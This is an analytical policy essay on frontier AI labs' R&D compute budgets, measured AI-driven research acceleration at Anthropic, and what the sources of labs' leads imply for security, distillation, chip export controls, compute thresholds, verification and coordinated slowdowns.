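Labs spend a lot looking for better methods, which would be odd if methods were cheap to find. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Zhipu, which had to disclose their compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. They estimated the cost of each released model's final run from its training compute, the speed its chips were likely to achieve and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour.

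| Company | Period | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| Zhipu | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

Zhipu's $189 million is nearly 80 times what all the experiments in Barnett's catalogue would cost today. Much of the difference must come from failures, repeated tests and fitting known methods into particular models. The budget also pays for work other than the search for methods, such as generating synthetic data and training models that a lab never releases.

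The OpenAI figure depends on documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, and the research cost was spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion. Assuming one year or three would put final runs at 12 or 8 per cent of the total, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on this guess.

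Suppose each company spent all the money it had left over on tests that each cost a tenth as much as its final runs. By this rough calculation, OpenAI could run about 94 tests, Zhipu 71 and MiniMax 34. OpenAI has 24 times as much money left over as Zhipu but could run only a third more tests, because each one would cost about $48 million instead of $2.7 million. On this simple picture, a richer lab tests about as many ideas as a poorer one, but in much larger models. Larger tests help most with methods whose gains change with scale, since a small test of such a method can mislead.

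Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can skip experiments that the leaders have already done. MiniMax's share fits that prediction, but Zhipu's doesn't. MiniMax's figure also relies on an uncertain estimate for its video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, its share falls to about 12 per cent, though that is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind them. Three companies are too few to show how much experimenting a follower can avoid.

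### AI systems as researchers

Labs can now use compute for research labour as well as experiments, by having their own models do the work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Anthropic rated work from internal records, such as Slack messages, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude was leading 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at any one time.

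Those figures describe who does the work but don't measure its speed. To measure that, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, 11 weeks of access to internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

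The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 when METR included other labs' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the result is right, but accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress.

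Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that helps to show why:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If staff did 12 times as much work with the same compute, progress would be 12^0.55, or 3.9, times as fast, twice what METR measured. This conversion may be wrong, though. Anthropic has suggested that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets that as a gain of about 40-fold and disagrees, guessing that about fivefold would be enough.

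Tadepalli's main objection is that METR gave AI too much credit for the acceleration. When researchers become more productive, their lab has good reason to buy them more compute, since otherwise they would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Allowing for this extra compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. The formula gives a similar answer. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain, and 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent is 44 per cent.

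Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use grew nearly fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. But the company's total compute spending had already been growing about fourfold a year, so the extra growth may be too small to explain half the acceleration.

AI-run research favors labs with a lot of compute, because the agents and their experiments both need chips. It also favors labs that keep their best models to themselves. Followers outside China can pay to use Claude as a researcher, but they can't buy the unreleased models that Anthropic's staff found most useful. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gains from AI-run research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected them to grow within a few years.

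The labs may also be keeping secret how they use AI in research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that revealing what drives the acceleration of its AI development would be commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic also had a reason to look as though it knew something valuable, because it was preparing to sell shares and, in Mowshowitz's reading of its filing (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), its business plan rested on AI that improves AI. But METR saw the removed evidence and found the acceleration, though it said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

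If Anthropic has doubled its pace and its followers haven't, the lag should already be growing. Suppose an open developer trailed Anthropic by four months in October 2025 and then kept to the old pace. Over the next year, Anthropic would make what used to be two years of progress, while the developer would make one. By October 2026, the developer would reach the level Anthropic had passed eight months earlier.

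Evaluators haven't seen a clear change of that size. By Raschka's count, the best open model was 93 days behind in early December 2026. Followers may have sped up too, by copying or using AI in their own research, or METR's estimate may be too high. But the acceleration may be mostly in models that Anthropic hasn't released, in which case the lag on public tests would start to lengthen only once those models are released.

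## What the answer changes for AI policy

A government that wants to keep its labs ahead, or to keep others from getting dangerous AI, has to choose what to control. If undisclosed methods explain the closed labs' lead, the government can protect those methods from theft, limit what labs publish, restrict researchers who change employers and stop rivals from distilling closed models. If scale explains the lead, it can restrict chip exports, cap developers' compute and inspect data centres. The United States has relied mostly on chip controls, and in November 2026 it extended them to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

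### What a rival would gain from a leak

The lag formula gives a rough value for stolen methods. Suppose a rival steals every method the leader has, and effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The table shows how far the rival trails before the theft and after it trains a new model with the stolen methods.

| Rival's compute | Advantage from the leader's methods | Lag before | Lag after |
|---|---|---|---|
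| Same as the leader's | 3× | 5 months | None |
| Same as the leader's | 10× | 10 months | None |
| A tenth of the leader's | 3× | 15 months | 10 months |
| A tenth of the leader's | 10× | 20 months | 10 months |

Stealing a lab's undisclosed methods saves a rival the same number of months whether it is rich or poor, but only a rich rival catches up. Security therefore matters most against competitors that already have the chips. Aschenbrenner warned that China could steal breakthroughs that would help it more than a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. On these numbers, China would still need chips to build a leading model with those breakthroughs, so each leak does less damage while export controls limit its chip supply.

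Stealing the leaders' methods probably gains less than the table suggests. Open developers with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute have trailed by two to ten months. If they were also missing methods worth a factor of 10, they would trail by 15 or 20 months, unless distillation were making up for most of those methods. If methods improve threefold a year and each one leaks within six months anyway, stealing all of them at once gains about two and a half months.

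Stealing weights is different because the thief gets the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it. The thief doesn't get the next model, but a government worried about misuse may care more about the stolen one.

### Guarding methods

Amodei asked the US government for help against industrial espionage, and Aschenbrenner wanted much stricter security at the labs. Better security would stop the kind of file copying that Linwei Ding did at Google for about a year. It wouldn't stop a rival that knows a method works from reconstructing it, as DeepSeek did with reasoning training.

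Legal limits on publication would slow followers that now read about new methods for free. Closed labs already hold back their most useful papers, so the limits would mostly affect universities and open developers, whose work the leading labs also read. Lambert's argument that American labs are losing the scientific ecosystem is partly an argument against restricting this open research.

Secrecy protects some methods better than others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) suggests that some methods may make small models worse and improve only large ones. A lab that can test only small models would see these methods fail and give up on them, but it may need only a few months of experiments to find a method that works at every size.

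Stricter rules on staff moves would mainly restrict rich American labs, since much of the hiring between labs is among them. xAI failed to get a court to protect it against such moves. Even a one-year ban on joining a competitor would delay the spread of a method by only a year, and researchers could still discuss it in the meantime.

### Distillation and open weights

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, transfers some of what the stronger model's compute produced, so it matters whether closed labs lead because of undisclosed methods or scale. If Epoch AI's guess is right, distillation shortens the lag of a follower with a tenth of the compute by five to seven months. Blocking it completely would then lengthen the lag by more than keeping every method secret would. If Lambert is right that followers get most of their ability from their own reinforcement learning,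 blocking distillation would lengthen the lag much less.

So far the labs have done most of the work of blocking distillation themselves. The official summary of the November rule covers chips and computing power but not distillation. In July 2026 the Hindustan Times reported that some people in the Trump administration wanted to put Chinese developers on trade blacklists or warn American companies against using their models. A warning would reduce the developers' sales in the United States, but it wouldn't stop them from collecting Claude's answers through resellers.

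A restriction on a closed model can help its open competitors, according to the same article. The government's hurried attempt to limit Claude Fable 5 to American citizens left the model unavailable worldwide for three weeks. Many companies then examined how much they depended on a single lab, and some tried open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, customers used the top American and Chinese labs' models about equally in May. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese models tripled, which would put Chinese use at about 1.8 times American use.

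Price also drew people to Chinese models. Artificial Analysis found that DeepSeek's most capable system cost an average of $0.04 per task in its tests, against $2.75 for Fable. Restrictions on Chinese models would therefore raise costs for American users, whether or not they slowed Chinese labs. The Chinese government is also said to be considering limits on foreign downloads of these models.

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a US export control on the weights of closed models. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), it required a licence to export the weights of models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. The bureau never enforced the framework, and its November 2026 rule removed the control on weights, according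 to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The control wouldn't have stopped a developer from publishing a model for anyone to download, because it covered only closed weights.

### Chip controls in 2026

American chip export controls now depend on where a company has its headquarters as well as where the chips are. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that the requirement covers those companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

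But the government had also made some sales easier. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to review applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The change covers chips below a limit on memory speed and below 21,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The bureau said it was acting to maintain American technological superiority.

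The November rule closed a gap in the controls that let Chinese companies rent the best chips in other countries, though they could not freely buy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the rule's aim as preventing companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre worldwide that gives such a company access to more than 12 million TPP. They also need one for most chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion.

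The rule covers several ways around the limit. It adds together the capacity of data centres that share computing work, and renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid the requirement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre that already has the chips needs permission if it later starts supplying a Chinese customer above the limit. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers also need a licence when someone else uses the access to train models for Chinese companies.

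Whether the rule works depends on enforcement, which has been slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, over possible export violations in 2024. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary said Commerce had been late to restrict chip sales to the company. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The House has passed its own bill on remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review chip licences and having Commerce track chips after they are sold.

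### What 750 chips can do

*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the limit of 12 million TPP equals the computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s. At the speed DeepSeek reported, 750 chips could repeat V3's training on text in about five months. V4-Pro would take 14 months, and a run the size of Grok 4's about 60 years. A Chinese lab that stayed below the limit could therefore train a model at the level of late 2024, but nothing near the size of today's largest models.

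The limit would also leave few chips for experiments. MiniMax's research and development budget of $141 million a year would rent about 8,000 chips at $2 an hour, so 750 chips would be less than a tenth of that. But a company could presumably rent up to 750 from each of several unconnected data centres. This wouldn't help much with one large training run, which needs the chips to work together, but it would help with small experiments, which can run separately.

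If the rule halved a follower's total compute, the follower's lag would grow by three months under the lag formula. The lag would reach nine months, as Tom's Hardware suggested it could, only if Chinese labs' effective compute fell to between a quarter and a half of what it would otherwise have been. Nobody outside the labs knows how much of their compute is rented abroad.

Chip controls have a larger effect if they slow the growth of followers' compute year after year. For example, a follower whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year while the leader's grows fivefold falls another three months behind each year. The controls also push followers to use chips more efficiently, and the Hindustan Times article attributes Chinese labs' progress with mixture-of-experts models partly to the chip shortage.

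### Why three studies disagree about limits on compute

Researchers disagree about whether limits on compute would slow the search for better methods, partly because they measured different things.

| Researchers | What they measured | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Compute used in the experiments that introduced 36 methods | Caps and export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much |
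| Gundlach and colleagues | How much a method gains as training runs get larger | Limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially |
| Mertens and colleagues | Finished models' scores against their training compute | No company or country is likely to keep a lead without superior compute |

Barnett asked which of the 36 methods researchers could still have found under a cap on computing. He considered a cap on operations, which would give each developer a budget of perhaps 10²¹ FLOP a month, and a cap on hardware, which would limit how many chips a developer could own. An authority could enforce the first through shared cloud computing or counters built into the chips. Even under a cap of eight H100s, researchers could still have found about half of the methods. He concluded that American export controls probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because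 those countries already have enough chips to continue it.

Barnett counts every method equally and treats a method as safe from a compute cap if its first experiments fit under the cap. The Transformer easily meets this test, but on Gundlach and colleagues' figures its advantage over the LSTM grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. If a cap held training runs to a hundredth of their normal size, developers would still discover the Transformer but would get only about a sixth of its usual advantage, a loss that Barnett's count leaves out.

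The two studies have similar implications for most of the small improvements to the Transformer since 2017. These improvements help models of every size by about the same amount, so a cap on compute does little to hinder them. The studies disagree mainly about rare changes of design. Barnett expects researchers to adapt to a shortage of compute. Gundlach and colleagues think that small experiments would miss some of the best ideas, though they haven't identified a method that does worse in small models and better in large ones.

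Who faces the limit also matters. A worldwide cap would stop everyone from testing methods at scale, while export controls stop only some countries, whose labs can still read about methods tested elsewhere. So under export controls, the effect that Gundlach and colleagues predict would be strong only if the leading labs kept their results secret.

Mertens and colleagues instead studied who has the best model. A country could keep inventing methods, as Barnett expects, and still trail countries with similar methods and more chips. Mertens and colleagues probably overestimate compute's share, but a share of half would support the same advice about leadership. They also found that the compute needed to reach a modest score had fallen by as much as 8,000-fold when they included small developers. Export controls may therefore preserve a lead but do little to keep last year's capabilities from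 spreading. Mertens and colleagues warn that this spread could make misuse cheaper.

None of the three studies measured the reinforcement learning behind many recent gains. Barnett thinks experiments on this later stage of training may have needed less compute than pretraining experiments, but he doesn't expect that to last as labs spend more on it. The typical method he projects for 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. A lab with 750 rented chips could do the 10²⁴ FLOP in six or seven weeks, so even then the November limit would be a modest obstacle to finding a single method.

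### Thresholds and inspections

A compute threshold is a size of training run above which a developer must report to the government, accept monitoring or stop. It is simple to define, and it works well if the most capable models always have the largest training runs. The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the Biden administration's framework would have covered Grok 4. On Epoch AI's estimates, it would have missed GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1. A threshold also becomes less strict as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now will need 10²⁵ in about two years.

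Barnett, who works at MIRI, still favours limits. He thinks safer development is worth some loss of speed, but that governments would need to make the caps very strict and combine them with other legal measures.

Governments would also have to check that other countries were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras straight away. Later chips could prove their location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, because the delay limits how far a chip can be from each server. Export controls make this easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries.

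Finding the chips doesn't show what they are used for. A data centre's operator could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could rerun part of it on computers that both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that the remaining chip hours were too few for a forbidden training run. Another option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 could have fast links between its chips but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send out text but too slow for the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in training.

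Reinforcement learning weakens that last idea. Most of its compute generates practice attempts, which are text, so a developer could produce them on restricted chips and do the rest of the work elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart focused on pretraining and accept that agreements may later have to cover other stages. They also worry that developers could combine many sites of about 5,000 chips each. By DeepSeek's figures, one such site could repeat V3's training on text in 22 days.

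Inspection is much more useful if scale explains the lead, because inspectors can count chips but have no similar way to measure a lab's methods. If methods explain it, a country could comply with every limit on training and still improve its methods through small experiments.

### The lead as time

A lead also gives its holder time to be careful. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after a time equal to the lead. If the leader only slows down, that time is the lead divided by the fraction of its speed that it gives up. The table assumes that the follower keeps its old speed.

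| Lead | Leader stops | Leader goes at half speed | Leader goes at 80% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | 5 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 20 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 40 months |

A single closed lab has a very short lead, because its closest competitor is usually another closed lab. In July 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were one point apart on the Artificial Analysis index. Closed labs as a group have a longer lead, since open models trail them by about four months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. An agreement among a few American companies could therefore give them months of lead time instead of the weeks each has alone.

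In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). How the company measures its lead could therefore decide whether it pauses.

In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed slowing down together in three steps: outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same and that Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Evaluators don't slow development by themselves,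 and the steps that would slow it need competitors to agree.

Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The usual objection to a slowdown is that Chinese labs would use the time to catch up, but that depends on the assumption that they would keep going at full speed.

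Whether a pause by the leading closed labs would also slow their followers depends on why those labs lead. If followers rely on leaked methods and on training with the leaders' model outputs, a pause would slow them too, because there would be no new models to learn from. If they advance mainly on their own compute, they would keep their pace until they caught up.

A pause also sets the leader back less if its lead comes from scale. Suppose a lab stops training and research for four months but keeps adding chips at the planned rate. When it resumes, it has as much compute as if it had never stopped, and has missed only four months of improvements in methods. If methods improve threefold a year, it loses a factor of 1.44, or about seven weeks of its usual progress. If they improve tenfold a year, it loses about ten weeks. Followers might still have the best released model for a while, and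 the lab would have to pay for chips that brought in no revenue from new models.

Leaders may also have more time than the public scores suggest. Anthropic held Fable 5 for an estimated 114 days before releasing it, nearly as long as followers' lag on public tests. A lab can use that time for safety testing without slowing its research. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, and followers haven't sped up, Anthropic could halve its pace and keep its lead.

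Scher and Thiergart think an international agreement may be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if the United States keeps its lead through strong export controls and very strong security around model weights. It could then regulate its own labs without fearing that others would overtake them. If that failed, the United States would need inspections in other countries. Most of the methods they describe need years of research, and even the special monitoring hardware they consider most promising might take nearly two years to design and test. The American lead is four to ten months, so any agreement reached before it ran out would have to start with inspectors visiting data centres in person.
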